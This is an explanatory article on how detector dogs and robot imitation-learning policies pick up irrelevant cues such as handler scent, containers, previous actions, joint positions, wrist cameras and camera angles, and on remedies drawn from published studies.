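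A half-hearted search makes this worse, because if the dog misses the explosive and nobody leads it there, the path will seem as empty as before. A dog that found only 6 of the 12 would end at 7/34, or 21 percent. Expecting the path to be empty thus makes the dog less likely to learn otherwise. An animal that gave more weight to recent days would recover faster, so counting is at best part of the explanation.

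A larger experiment also found that dogs can keep the skill but not use it in a particular place. In *Vigilance of Detector Dogs in Repetitive Searches*, Angle and Waggoner report that dogs that had encountered no targets at a work site for six and a half weeks found only 23 percent of those later hidden there, although they had performed normally in their training setting up to a week before.

A dog may fail in a new place for reasons other than the place itself. Aviles-Rosa, McGuinness and Hall (2021), in *Case Study*, investigated why two certified dogs had missed an explosive in a suspicious bag. They tested seven dog teams from the same agency. The dogs could find the agency's 30-gram training sample, but most missed 13 kilograms of the confiscated explosive in a similar scenario. Most could find a 30-gram piece of the confiscated explosive, though less reliably than the training sample.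 Even after further training made them proficient with the small piece, they still did poorly with the large quantity. The amount was therefore a large part of the problem, and a trainer who listed only places and people would have overlooked it.

### The materials

Besides the target odor, a training sample carries the odors of its container, the person who prepared it and whatever was stored beside it. Many of these other odors are absent from the empty boxes, so the dog can use them to tell where to respond.

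*Methodological Considerations in Canine Olfactory Detection Research* (Lazarowski, Krichbaum and colleagues, 2020) describes a preliminary study in which dogs trained on tiny amounts of an explosive turned out to be detecting plasticizers, chemicals from the plastic pipettes used to prepare the samples.

The person who handles the samples can also become a cue. One handler told Sucher and colleagues, "Your trainer actually becomes part of the dog's scent picture". Gloves may reduce the person's scent but add their own odor. Some handlers said that gloves and tape were the hardest distractors to train for, because people use them to package the explosives. One dog alerted to a type of sample container that was new to it. Its handler thought the dog had learned that anything unfamiliar was likely to bring a reward, in which case novelty was the irrelevant cue.

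The survey by Sucher and colleagues is better evidence about how handlers work than about what controls their dogs' behavior. It drew 102 responses, 62 of them complete, from 29 states. Because the researchers recruited through social media and dog associations, they may have missed handlers without such connections. Ninety percent of respondents trained for more than four hours a week, but 26 percent used no formal training guide. In the interviews, some handlers held beliefs about odors that did not match the research. Handlers' accounts are a good source of entries for the list, but those entries need testing.

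Lazarowski and colleagues warn that if one person handles the targets and another handles the blanks to prevent contamination, the dog may learn to tell the two people apart, even if both wear fresh gloves. The tiger study may have had this problem, because separate assistants handled the target and non-target samples, and each species' droppings had their own bricks. The researchers boiled the bricks before testing, but that would not have removed scent an assistant left afterward. Such scent wouldn't explain why the dogs did worse with a stranger, since the samples were the same for both handlers, but the possibility leaves some doubt about whether the dogs relied only on tiger odor.

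Odors can mix in storage before anyone opens a sample. *A Review of the Types of Training Aids Used for Canine Detection* (Simon, Lazarowski and colleagues, 2020) describes a 1997 study by Hallowell and colleagues of dogs trained on nine explosives that had been stored in the same bunker. The dogs could identify only the explosives that evaporate most readily. Contamination is a likely cause, because strong vapors from one explosive could have settled on all the others. But explosives that barely evaporate are also harder to smell, and all nine were stored together, so the study cannot separate the two causes.

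A controlled study of stored samples, also reviewed by Lazarowski and colleagues, confirms at least the chemical part of this explanation. Researchers put birch, clove and anise oils on separate cotton swabs, sealed the swabs in glass vials, canning jars or Mylar bags, and stored the sealed samples of all three oils together in a larger jar for 24 weeks. A component of birch oil reached the clove and anise samples in all three kinds of container, and the researchers first detected contamination in week one. The study measured vapors and did not test dogs. A stronger test would train some dogs on clean samples and others on contaminated ones, then test both groups on the pure target.

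Goldblatt (2015), one of the researchers in the path experiments, collected further warning signs in *The problem of inconsistent results in dog work*. When several dogs sniffed the same samples in turn, the first dog found fewer targets and usually gave more false alerts than the second and third, as if the earlier dogs had marked the targets. False alert counts also differed between samples prepared in two rooms, either because of contamination or because the rooms smelled different. In another case, dogs trained to detect disease responded to ordinary hospital air more than 30 percent of the time. If all the patients' samples come from a hospital and the healthy people's samples come from elsewhere, dogs can tell the two groups apart by hospital air alone.

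Goldblatt also describes certified bed-bug dogs that found an average of 44 percent of infestations in real apartments but did very well when testers planted the bugs. He suspects that the dogs located the planted bugs by human scent or by the container. But real infestations may also be harder to find, so this case is only suggestive.

Even a clean sample can mislead a dog if the trainer keeps reusing it. Simon and colleagues describe dogs that learned to detect prostate cancer in one set of samples but did worse on samples from new people. The dogs had apparently memorized the individual samples instead of learning what the cancer samples had in common.

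Trainers can deal with many of these odors by preparing a matched blank, an identical container that has been handled the same way, with the same gloves and tape, but has never held the target. The odors then no longer distinguish the target sample from the blank. Trainers can use the list to work out what the blank has to match.

### A worked checklist

Suppose Ana plans to train a dog to find TNT in a warehouse on weekday mornings. The dog will later search a bus station with other handlers. Before the first session, Ana fills in the table, describing how she would run the training without precautions.

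| Feature | When the dog earns a reward | When it does not | At the bus station |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's handler | Ana | Ana | One of four officers |
| Person who prepared the sample | Ana, with gloves | An assistant, without gloves | A stranger |
| Container | A tin opened that morning | A tin left open for days | Luggage or a sealed parcel |
| Storage | A cupboard shared with other explosives | A clean shelf | Unknown |
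| Target | The same two 30-gram blocks | None | Any batch, from a few grams to many kilograms |
| Traces of other dogs | Saliva on tins that earlier dogs chose | Little or none | Usually none |
| Hiding place | Drawers and car door seams | Everywhere else | Anywhere |
| Building | The warehouse | The corridor outside it | The station |
| Handler's hands | Reaching for the ball | Still | Still, because the officer does not know the answer |
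| Onlookers | An instructor | The same instructor | Crowds |
| Time | Weekday mornings | Weekday mornings | Day and night |

The dog could use a feature to decide where to respond or whether to search if the second and third columns differ. If those columns match but the last one differs, the dog may search less well at the station, even if it has learned the right odor. Some features carry both risks, such as the container, which differs between rewarded and unrewarded samples and will be different again at the station.

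The British government's *Detection dog guidance note series*, published by NPSA, describes a dog trained to freeze when it makes a find. The dog notices its handler getting a tennis ball ready, and it freezes. Rewarding the dog at that moment teaches it to respond to the ball. The guidance also lists the room, the equipment and the instructor as possible signs that rewards are available. It advises training in different venues and weather, at different times of day, and with different people watching.

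Ana listed hiding places because of a complaint from an evaluator quoted in *Expert Perspectives on the Performance of Explosive Detection Canines*, who says that trainers keep putting explosives in car door hinges and behind headlights, where no attacker would put them. Southwest Research Institute's *Olfactory Acuity in Selected Animals* (1974), a report for the US Army on detecting mines, notes that animals easily memorize where the mines are if they walk the same trail more than once in close succession. Freshly dug soil also gave the mines away, so the trainers raked the practice lanes smooth.

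The container entry covers differences that people may think trivial, such as whether a parcel is sealed. In *Improving Explosive Detection Dog Performance in Sealed Parcel Searches*, 13 dog teams at first found only 27 percent of the explosives in sealed parcels, but they found 61 percent after brief training on such parcels. In *Dogs can discriminate between human baseline and psychological stress condition odours*, the researchers used fresh samples for both the target and the alternatives when the discrimination test began, so that the dogs could not choose by how long a sample had been open. They also wiped the sample holders with alcohol between trials in case a dog had licked one.

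Ana won't be able to change everything on the list, so she should start with the features that most reliably separate rewarded from unrewarded trials. Among these, she should first change the ones a dog notices easily, because the dog will probably learn the most about them. Her own senses are a poor guide to which those are, since a trace of glove too faint for her to smell may be stronger to the dog than the TNT.

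### The same list for a robot

Much of this table also applies to a robot arm that learns from demonstrations, but the first comparison changes. Demonstrators often record only successful attempts, so there may be no unrewarded trials. The trainer can instead compare the recordings of one task with those of another, such as picking up a cup and picking up a bowl. The policy could use any difference between the two sets to choose which movement to make.

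An operator who is visible in the images can give away the task. If the operator stands to the left of the table for every cup and to the right for every bowl, the policy can predict the movement from the operator's position. An operator who always stands in the same place doesn't give away the task this way, but the images will look different when the robot works alone. A sleeve at the edge of the picture or a shadow on the table can cause the same problems.

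The operator's habits are harder to notice. One person may always start with the robot's arm high when demonstrating the cup and low when demonstrating the bowl. If the policy receives the arm's position as an input, it can tell the tasks apart without using the image of either object. Two operators who split the tasks create a similar problem, because each has their own speed and way of approaching an object.

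Time of day matters because it changes the light. If all the cups are recorded in the morning and all the bowls in the afternoon, the brightness of the window reliably indicates the task. Recording everything at noon removes that cue but leaves the robot with no experience of evening light. The objects' starting positions correspond to the hiding places, and the one cup and one bowl that happened to be in the laboratory correspond to the 30-gram blocks.

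The list for a robot can omit storage odors and saliva unless the robot has a chemical sensor. The robot also has no bond with its operator, although unfamiliar images may still make it hesitate. Its trainer can find features that the list missed more easily than Ana can, because the recordings contain everything the policy can learn from the demonstrations, whereas Ana cannot smell what her dog smells.

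## Choosing what a robot is allowed to observe

A robot's developer decides which sensor readings the policy receives, whereas a trainer cannot switch off part of a dog's sense of smell. If an input predicts the action but isn't a reason for it, the developer can leave it out. The policy may then perform better despite having less information, as *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) explains.

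"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" gives the example of a network that learns to drive by imitating a person. One version sees the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on as soon as the driver brakes. Another sees the same image with the dashboard masked. Both predict the person's braking accurately. On the road, the version that can't see the dashboard drives well, but the other brakes only when the light is already on. Since braking is what turns the light on, the light stays off and the car doesn't stop.

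Recent events affect both what the sensors record and what the driver does, so some features of the image correlate with the driver's action without influencing it. This correlation also holds in held-out recordings, but it breaks when the policy takes over, because the policy's own actions then produce the next image. A policy that relies on such a feature can therefore fail even in the same car, on the same road and with the same trainer.

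De Haan and colleagues tested this on five simulated tasks: MountainCar (a weak car has to get up a hill), Hopper (a one-legged robot), and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. For each task they trained two policies with the same network design and demonstrations. One policy's input included the demonstrator's previous action, either as an extra number or, in the Atari games, as a small digit on the screen. The other policy received random noise in place of the number, or the game screen without the digit.

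All the policies predicted held-out demonstrations with almost no error. When they acted for themselves, the policies that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to reach the same reward, or never reached it. In Pong, the policy that saw the digit predicted the demonstrations better than the policy that didn't, but played worse.

The researchers had planted these cues, but they also cite a case where one arose naturally. Wang and colleagues (2019) trained policies to drive in the video game GTA V. A policy that received the car's recent path predicted held-out driving better than one that did not, but when it drove, it went only about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4, with wide variation).

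### Learning which inputs to ignore

De Haan and colleagues proposed a remedy that begins by learning a policy for every possible choice of inputs. Suppose the observation X consists of n features. Each feature either influences the expert's action or does not, which gives 2ⁿ candidate causal graphs. A list G of n zeros and ones describes each graph. The network receives G and a copy of X with the excluded features set to zero. Training repeatedly draws a new G at random, so one network learns to act under all the graphs. For a car that observes two features, a pedestrian ahead and the brake light, the network learns four policies: one that uses both, one for each feature alone, and one that uses neither.

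The demonstrations cannot show which policy is right, so the next step is to collect new evidence. One way is to let the policies act. The robot runs the policy for one graph through a whole episode and records the total reward. A linear regression then estimates how much each feature adds to the reward,

reward ≈ b + w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … + wₙGₙ,

and the next episode favors graphs with a high estimate. With 30 features there are about a billion graphs but only 30 weights to estimate. The price is that the regression treats each feature's contribution as separate, so it may undervalue a feature that helps only in combination with another.

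The other way is to ask the expert. The program collects the situations in which the policies disagree most, the expert says what they would do in each, and the program gives more weight to the graphs whose policies match those answers. One such situation would be a pedestrian in front of the car while the brake light is off, which is in effect a crossed test.

On MountainCar and Hopper, acting identified the correct inputs within tens of episodes. Generative adversarial imitation learning, which also learns by acting, needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on Hopper. Asking the expert gave smaller gains on these two tasks and did not work on the Atari games. Acting worked on the Atari games once a separate network had compressed each screen into 30 or 50 numbers. In Pong and UpNDown, the chosen policies performed as well as policies that had never received the digit.

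The method depends on that compression because each number should stand for one thing. When de Haan and colleagues mixed MountainCar's three input numbers, the score fell from −137 to −145 for the version that learns by acting and from −140 to −165 for the version that questions an expert. They tested the method only in simple simulations. Real camera images do not come in separate features, and trying out bad policies on a physical robot can break things, so most of the later work starts from an input that the developer already suspects.

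### The copycat problem

Past observations are the input most often suspected of misleading a robot. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) described the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. It arises when the expert's actions change slowly and the policy can work out the last action from past observations. The policy can then predict the demonstrations well by repeating the previous action.

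Suppose a car has two actions, stop and drive, and its demonstrator switches between them once every 100 steps. From two successive images, a policy can tell whether the car was moving, which reveals its previous action. If the policy repeats that action, it matches the demonstrator on 99 steps out of 100. But once the car has stopped at a red light, the policy keeps it stopped after the light turns green, because its previous action was to stop.

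The previous action is an irrelevant cue, but it matches the right action 99 percent of the time in the demonstrations, so a policy that only repeats it would score 99 percent on them. A policy that watches the traffic light but misreads it on 2 steps in 100 would score 98 percent. A developer who compared these scores would choose the first policy, even though the previous action matches the right one less often once the car drives itself. Under that policy, a stopped car would keep repeating the stop and never start.

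Wen and colleagues tested whether imitating policies for six simulated robots copied previous actions. They removed speeds from the input, so a policy needed two successive observations to infer motion. They then trained a small network to predict each action from the previous nine. In all six tasks, the imitating policy's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. For the humanoid, the prediction error was 0.018 for the imitator and 0.69 for the expert. Under some policies, a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah never left its starting position.

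In five of the six tasks, policies with two observations still scored higher than policies with one, because a single set of positions does not show speed. Wen and colleagues therefore kept the past observation and changed what the policy could extract from it. One part of the network turns the observations into internal features, and a second network learns to recover the previous action from those features. Training penalizes the features whenever the second network succeeds. That network also receives the current action, so the penalty applies only to information about the previous action that the current one does not contain. Otherwise, training would also remove information that the policy needs, since the two actions are usually similar.

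With a further penalty on excess information, the reward on a walking task rose from 592 to 1,296, compared with the expert's 2,428. On Hopper, it rose from 293 to 1,086. Without the further penalty, the Hopper version made about ten times the ordinary imitator's error in predicting the expert's next action, but earned more than twice the reward. The method helped little on the humanoid task and did not significantly improve performance when the input was images.

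A simpler remedy gives more weight in training to the moments when the expert's action changes. If the action changes once in 100 steps and that step is counted 99 times, the score of the car that copies the last action falls from 99 to 50 percent. *BPP* (Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) lists this among earlier remedies but argues that copying the last action is only one of the shortcuts that a long history makes possible.

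### Keeping a few past frames

Some tasks require memory. In one task from Mark and colleagues, a two-armed robot had to put two handfuls of marshmallows into a bowl and then press a button. A policy that received only the current image often pressed the button after one handful.

Giving the policy every past image causes a different problem. If each of ten grasps can succeed or slip, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible histories. Human demonstrators rarely slip, so they record very few of these, and the policy soon encounters a history unlike any in its training data. In the marshmallow task, policies with the full history sometimes made the dropping motion with an empty gripper, as if replaying a demonstration.

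Mark and colleagues kept only the past frames that show an important event, such as a drawer coming open. A developer describes the event in words, and a general image-and-text model, Gemini 3 Pro, checks the wrist camera for it once a second. The policy receives the current image and the first frame of each event, so a history with three missed grasps looks the same as one with none. Gemini 3 Pro takes three to five seconds to answer, so during training they also withheld event frames from the last three seconds.

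The table gives success rates on the physical robot. Past-action prediction, the strongest competing method, uses the full history and also trains the policy to predict its earlier actions.

| Task | Current image only | Full history | Past-action prediction | Key frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search drawers for a key | 11.1% | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Two handfuls of marshmallows | 40% | 25% | 35% | 65% |
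| Replace a mug | 0% | 5% | 40% | 60% |
| Take apart and rebuild a stack | 6.5% | 21% | 52% | 56% |
| Average | 14.4% | 12.8% | 31.8% | 53.6% |

Mark and colleagues report a relative gain of about 70 percent over the best competing method. The absolute difference is 22 percentage points, and on the stacking task it is only four. The robot still failed two out of three drawer searches, partly because it dropped keys inside drawers, which never happened in the demonstrations. Sometimes the image-and-text model misclassified an empty hand as full, and the robot pressed the button too early.

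Two further experiments support the explanation that the demonstrations cover too few histories. In a simulated task that required a seven-digit password, Mark and colleagues trained a full-history policy to keep count of the buttons pressed. This training made the count more accurate on new demonstrations, but on the policy's own attempts the count's accuracy fell from 86 to 18 percent and the success rate fell from 56 to 19 percent. In the mug task, the full-history policy matched the key-frame policy once it had enough demonstrations. Key frames therefore reduce the number of demonstrations needed, and a developer with a very large and varied collection may not need them.

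Developers who must keep the full history can make the policy predict further ahead. Policies that predicted 50 actions at a time kept track of the password much better on their own attempts than policies that predicted ten. This may be because copying the last action causes more error over a longer prediction, which gives training more to correct. The copying car's last action is still right one step later 99 percent of the time, but only about 75 percent of the time on average over the next 50 steps.

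### Joint positions

Most robot policies also receive the positions of the arm's joints or of its hand. These numbers are precise, and in similar demonstrations they nearly determine the next movement. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, trained π0, a large pretrained policy, to put a pen in a holder, with the table always 80 centimeters high. They then changed the table's height and counted successes in 30 attempts.

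| Arm position in the policy's input | 72 cm | 80 cm | 90 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Included | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Included, with the height corrected by hand | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Included, with random errors of up to 5 cm in training | 24 | 30 | 11 |
| Left out | 30 | 30 | 17 |
| Left out, with two wide-angle wrist cameras | 30 | 30 | 29 |

In the second row, the table and the images were the same as in the first, but correcting one number restored every success, so the wrong number had caused the failures. All five versions were perfect at the original height, so an ordinary test would have shown no difference between them.

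Leaving the position out of the policy's input worked only under two conditions. First, the policy had to output hand movements relative to the hand's current position, such as two centimeters down, because the correct movement for a given camera view is then the same at any table height. When it output joint-angle changes instead, it never succeeded with the table or the holder moved, because the same change in angle moves the hand differently in different poses. Second, the cameras had to show everything the task required. With only an overhead camera, success at new heights was 22 percent.

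The overhead camera hurt performance once the robot had two wide-angle wrist cameras. The overhead image changes when the table moves, but the wrist images stay much the same. On a table 100 centimeters high, the policy always failed with the overhead camera and always succeeded without it.

Letting a policy observe joint positions can reduce its success even when the robot's surroundings stay the same. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, compared policies on eight simulated tasks in which the objects' starting places varied. Success averaged 73 percent with images alone and 63 percent with images and the arm's state. To find out when the arm's state reduced success, they ran the image-only policy on an assembly task and replaced ten steps of its actions with the other policy's. The replacement clearly reduced success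 when the arm had to find its next target, but made little difference while the arm was moving steadily.

Their explanation resembles overshadowing. The arm's state reduces the prediction error quickly, leaving little error for the image part of the network to learn from. Lu and colleagues therefore shrank the training steps for the arm's state when the motion was changing. Average success rose to 81 percent, and the new policies beat the image-only ones on all eight simulated tasks and on six physical ones. Randomly hiding the arm's state during training gave 73 percent, no better than leaving it out. The arm's state was therefore useful, particularly for threading, which needs precision, and for a task in which the target was partly out of sight.

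*Policy-Induced Hand Priors in Humanoid Dual-Arm Manipulation* (2026) also raises the possibility that the arm's starting pose reveals the task. If so, varying the starting pose between demonstrations of the same task would remove that cue while still letting the robot observe its pose.

### The wrist camera

A camera on the robot's wrist gives a close view of whatever the gripper approaches. In demonstrations the operator reaches for the right object, so the object that fills the wrist image is nearly always the target. A policy can therefore learn to grasp whatever fills that image. Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026), in *PerturBot*, tested this by placing a distracting object in the wrist camera's view. The vision-language-action model π0.5 reached for the distractor in 68 percent of 50 trials.

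Without the wrist camera, the policy chose the distractor in 12 percent of trials, but it selected the object it had been told to pick up in only 48 percent of trials, down from 88 percent. Its success on 50 ordinary pick-and-place layouts fell from 42 percent (21 successes) to 26 percent (13 successes). Chance could partly explain the lower success rate, but the drop in selecting the right object is too large for that. When Liu and colleagues kept the camera and added distractors to its images during training, the policy chose the distractor in 36 percent of trials and succeeded on 52 percent of the layouts.

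Another option is to hide the wrist camera's view for only part of the task. Peng, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *AC-VLA*, reasoned that a robot needs this view to grasp an object but much less to carry it. Once the gripper has closed, the image mainly shows the held object. Because each object always went to the same place in training, the robot could learn to choose the destination from the object alone. They therefore hid the wrist view during carrying in training, but left it on when the trained robot was used. On new combinations of familiar objects and destinations, π0.5's success rate rose from 35.5 to 47.3 percent in one set of tasks and from 46.6 to 67.0 percent in another. On the familiar tasks, it fell by less than one percentage point.

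Peng and colleagues also found that removing the wrist view from π0.5 cut its success on LIBERO, a common set of simulated robot-arm tasks, from at least 93 percent to below 3 percent, and they present this as evidence of a shortcut. The drop shows that the policy depended on the wrist camera, but a policy that used the camera properly to guide its grasp would fail too. Policies can also depend heavily on a fixed camera. In *See What Matters* (2026), blanking the fixed camera's image in a trained policy cut success on LIBERO's long tasks to 18 percent.

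To learn how much a task needs an input, a developer has to train a new policy without it, because switching the input off in a finished policy only measures how much that policy relies on it. *TAVIS* (2026) reports such a comparison for a humanoid robot. Without wrist cameras, average success fell from 47.1 to 27.5 percent when the remaining camera moved with the head, and from 38.8 to 22.5 percent when it was fixed. Success did not fall for one single-task policy with the moving camera. Each condition had only one training run, so small differences mean little, but the wrist view clearly carried useful information.

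A wrist camera can also conceal a different shortcut, a policy's reliance on a familiar view of the scene. *Selective Cross-View Consistency for World Action Models* (2026) cites results for the VLA OpenVLA-OFT in tests with altered camera views. The policy succeeded in 56.4 percent of trials with its wrist camera and in 10.4 percent without it. A developer who saw only the higher score might conclude that the policy could cope with a new view of the scene, when much of its success depended on the wrist camera.

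### When to leave an input out

A developer can remove an input if the remaining inputs determine the right action at every moment of the task. To check this, the developer can search the recordings for pairs of moments that look alike without the input but require different actions. For example, the marshmallow bowl looks the same after one handful as after two, so that robot needs some record of the past. If such pairs exist, it is better to keep only the part of the input that distinguishes them.

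| Input | What it can give away | What the task may lose without it | A smaller change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past frames | The last action and the demonstrator's routine | Speed, and which steps are complete | Keep a few key frames |
| Joint positions | The next movement in a familiar demonstration | Precision, and the arm's position when the cameras miss it | Shrink this input's training steps, or add noise |
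| Wrist camera | The object the demonstrator chose | The close view needed for grasping | Hide it after the grasp, or add distractors |
| Dashboard | That the driver is already braking | Speed and warnings | Mask only the brake light |

Whether to let a driving robot see the dashboard is the easiest of these decisions, since no driver needs the brake light to know when to brake. But the robot can also learn from the speedometer to repeat what the car is already doing, because a car that is standing still in the recordings usually stays still on the next step.

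If no such pairs turn up, the developer should train one policy with the input and one without it, then run both with the suspected cue changed. Comparing their prediction errors on recordings is not enough. In *Let It Be Simple* (2026), a small policy without the arm's state matched recorded LIBERO demonstrations as accurately as the full policy. When it controlled the arm, it succeeded in 18.2 percent of trials on one set of tasks and 2.0 percent on the set of long tasks, while the full policy succeeded in at least 85 percent on every set. However, when Zhao and colleagues had earlier removed the same kind of input from π0, it succeeded in 94.5 percent of LIBERO trials, compared with 93.8 percent with the input. The two policies differ in size and design, so a result for one policy may not hold for another.

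Removing an input can also make the policy rely on something else. Zhao and colleagues warn that their policies that don't observe joint positions may be sensitive to the background and may need more training when moved to a new place. On two-armed robots, the idle arm sometimes moved unexpectedly when its camera image changed.

Permanently removing an input is riskier for a robot that will have many tasks, because an input that is useless for one may be essential for another. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues raise this objection in *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), and instead keep the images and train the policy not to rely on the visual cue. Hiding inputs only during training is a compromise, but the results depend on which inputs are hidden. In *Robust Bimanual Vision-Language-Action Models via Embarrassingly Simple Modality Masking* (2026), hiding camera views, instructions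 and some of the policy's internal signals together raised average success on three two-armed tasks from 23.7 to 64.0 percent. Hiding camera views alone gave 34.0 percent, and a standard method that drops whole inputs at random gave 24.1 percent.

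## Collecting training data in which the cues come apart

A developer who has to keep an input can still collect data in which it doesn't predict the task. If demonstrators record every task from every camera position, the position no longer indicates which movement comes next, and a policy that relies on position will get training examples wrong. Which cue is easier to learn then matters much less, because only the intended cue fits all the data.

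### A million recordings in separate clusters

*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which three robot policies in a simulator were told to put a spoon on a towel. All three had learned from Open X-Embodiment, a pool of more than a million robot recordings from many laboratories. The pool contains demonstrations of this task, yet all three policies consistently tried to pick up a coke can, a task from a different collection in the pool. Something in the scene probably resembled that other collection, though the test doesn't show what.

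To see how so much data could leave room for this, Xing and colleagues examined 27 of the pool's collections. They ran the first image of each recording through pretrained networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, so that similar images end up close together. If d is the distance between two images drawn at random from a collection, then

diversity = 1 ÷ average of exp(−t d²),

where a larger t means that only very similar images count against the collection. If all the images are identical, the diversity is 1. With t set to 20, the robot collections scored far below ordinary photograph collections. Even DROID, whose makers had tried hard for variety, was several orders of magnitude less diverse.

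That gap is smaller than it sounds, because the exponential magnifies small differences. A collection would score about 150 if its images were all 0.5 apart, and about 360,000 if they were all 0.8 apart. Also, pictures of robot arms at tables will always look more alike than pictures of animals and streets.

The separation between the collections is more worrying. Photograph collections overlap when plotted by similarity, but the robot collections form separate clusters. Only 165 of the pool's 182,158 tasks occur in more than one collection, so a policy that recognizes a laboratory's table can narrow down the task considerably.

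The same thing happens within single datasets. In one from Berkeley, people moving around the laboratory changed the background while the operators worked through their tasks, so particular backgrounds coincided with particular tasks. In one from Carnegie Mellon, each scene had its own tasks. A third dataset, Language Table, also falls into clusters, but these did no harm because they came only from occasional lighting changes unrelated to the task.

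Xing and colleagues suspect that the size of the gaps matters too. Different laboratories word their instructions similarly, but their images look very different. In a linear model, doubling the distance between two groups of viewpoints roughly doubles how fast the viewpoint's weight grows at first, much as a larger input did for the jacket's weight earlier. This would explain why the policies followed the scene instead of the instruction, but the calculation covers only the start of training in a very simple model.

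### One arm and two camera angles

In the same work, Xing and colleagues trained the robot arm that followed the camera angle. They recorded 20 demonstrations of putting a bag of tissues on a plate, all from a camera on the left, and 20 of putting a bag of snacks on the plate, all from a camera on the right. Both bags were on the table every time. After training π0 on these recordings, they swapped the cameras and asked for the snacks while using the left camera and the tissues while using the right, with ten trials each.

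People watched a video of every trial and scored it for shortcut use. A trial scored 1 if the arm clearly went for the bag that matched the camera, 0.5 if it hesitated or aimed between the two bags, and 0 if it tried to follow the instruction, even unsuccessfully. The average score is the shortcut rate, with each 0.5 trial counted as half a shortcut.

| Training data | Shortcut score | Success on crossed trials |
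|---|---|---|
| Two objects, each from its own camera | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| The same, plus a third object from both cameras | 0 | 0.75 |
| The same, plus synthetic views from the other camera | 0.15 | 0.55 |

Adding a third object helped even though nobody recorded the tissues from the right or the snacks from the left. In the original data, each camera had only one instruction, so the policy could ignore the words. The third object was recorded from both angles, so each camera now had two instructions, and the policy had to use the words to choose between them. This also gave the policy practice at making the same movement from different views.

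Adding the third object also added demonstrations, and no policy in the comparison was trained on the same number of extra recordings of the old pairings. Such recordings couldn't have separated the two cues, so they are unlikely to explain a shortcut score of zero, but they might explain part of the improvement in success. The original policy succeeded in 4 of 20 trials, compared with 15 for the one trained with the third object and 11 for the one trained with synthetic views. The gain from the third object is too large to be luck, but its lead over the synthetic views could be.

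For the synthetic views, a program called ZeroNVS generated an image of what the other camera would have seen, so every recording existed from both angles. In principle, this should separate the cues better than a third object does, because it supplies the missing combinations directly. Flaws in the generated images may have limited the benefit.

Xing and colleagues also tried swapping the objects in existing recordings. They recorded each fruit alone, the banana from the left camera on a yellow tablecloth and the watermelon from the right camera on a bare table, so two irrelevant cues, the camera and the background, changed together. A program cut the fruit out of each image, filled in the background and pasted the other fruit in the same place. It then put the original fruit elsewhere in the image as a distraction. This lowered the shortcut score from 0.8 to 0.25 on the real arm, and from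 1.0 to 0.68 in a simulator with scenes from two laboratories' collections.

These scores measure which object the arm reached for, not whether it could pick the object up. A movement recorded with a banana may grip a watermelon badly, so swapping probably works best between objects of similar size and shape. Swapping is still useful when a developer has only the old recordings.

### How much the camera angle reveals

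Xing and colleagues derived a formula for how strongly pooled data ties the irrelevant cue to the task. It uses *entropy*, the average number of yes-or-no answers, or bits, needed to identify something. Identifying one of four equally likely objects takes 2 bits. The *mutual information* between object and viewpoint is the average number of bits that knowing the viewpoint provides about the object.

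Take two collections of equal size that have no object and no viewpoint in common. Within each collection, the viewpoint is independent of the object. Let u be the object and v the viewpoint, with subscripts for the two collections. Identifying an object in the pool takes one bit to say which collection it belongs to, plus the average entropy within a collection:

H(u) = 1 + ½[H(u₁) + H(u₂)].

The same holds for v. Knowing the viewpoint tells you the collection and nothing more about the object, so the mutual information, I, is exactly 1 bit. The formula divides it by the average of the two entropies. If C stands for H(u₁) + H(u₂) + H(v₁) + H(v₂), then

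normalized value = 2I ÷ [H(u) + H(v)] = 2 ÷ (2 + C/2) = 4 ÷ (C + 4).

With one object and one viewpoint in each collection, C is 0 and the value is 1. With four objects and four viewpoints in each, every entropy is 2 bits, C is 8 and the value falls to 4/12, or 0.33. The viewpoint still gives one bit of information about the object, and the value fell only because the object and the viewpoint each have higher entropy. The drop therefore does not mean that variety has removed two thirds of the problem.

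The extra variety still helps. With one object per collection, a policy that uses only the viewpoint is right every time in training. With four, it is right a quarter of the time, and to do better it has to use the instruction as well. But it may use the viewpoint to narrow eight objects down to four, and the instruction only to choose among those four. In a crossed test, such a policy would choose from the wrong four.

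Only overlap between the collections reduces the one bit of mutual information between object and viewpoint. If the third object makes up half of each collection, half of all recordings show an object that gives no information about the viewpoint, and the mutual information is half a bit. If every object appears equally often from every viewpoint, it is zero.

| Data | Bits revealed by the viewpoint | Normalized value |
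|---|---|---|
| One object and one viewpoint in each collection | 1 | 1 |
| Four objects and four viewpoints in each, none shared | 1 | 0.33 |
| Two objects with their own viewpoints, and a third with both | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Every object from every viewpoint | 0 | 0 |

The second row looks better than the third by the normalized value, although its viewpoint reveals twice as much information, so a trainer should calculate the bits as well. The bits measure how useful the wrong cue could be, but neither number predicts whether a policy will use it. For example, the real arm's shortcut score fell to zero with a third object in the data, although the viewpoint still revealed some information.

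Xing and colleagues tested the effect of variety in LIBERO, where a simulated arm had to put a bowl on a red plate. The tasks differed in where the bowl started, and the instruction named that place. The training data came in two collections, each with its own range of camera angles and its own set of starting places. The researchers tested three policies: π0; MiniVLA, a smaller VLA; and Diffusion Policy, which receives images but no instruction.

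The policies relied less on the shortcut when each collection covered a wider range of angles and when the gap between the two ranges was smaller. They usually stopped going to the wrong place before they learned to complete the task, so a trainer who watches only the success rate would miss the first sign of improvement. More starting places in each collection helped the two policies that receive instructions but not Diffusion Policy, which receives none.

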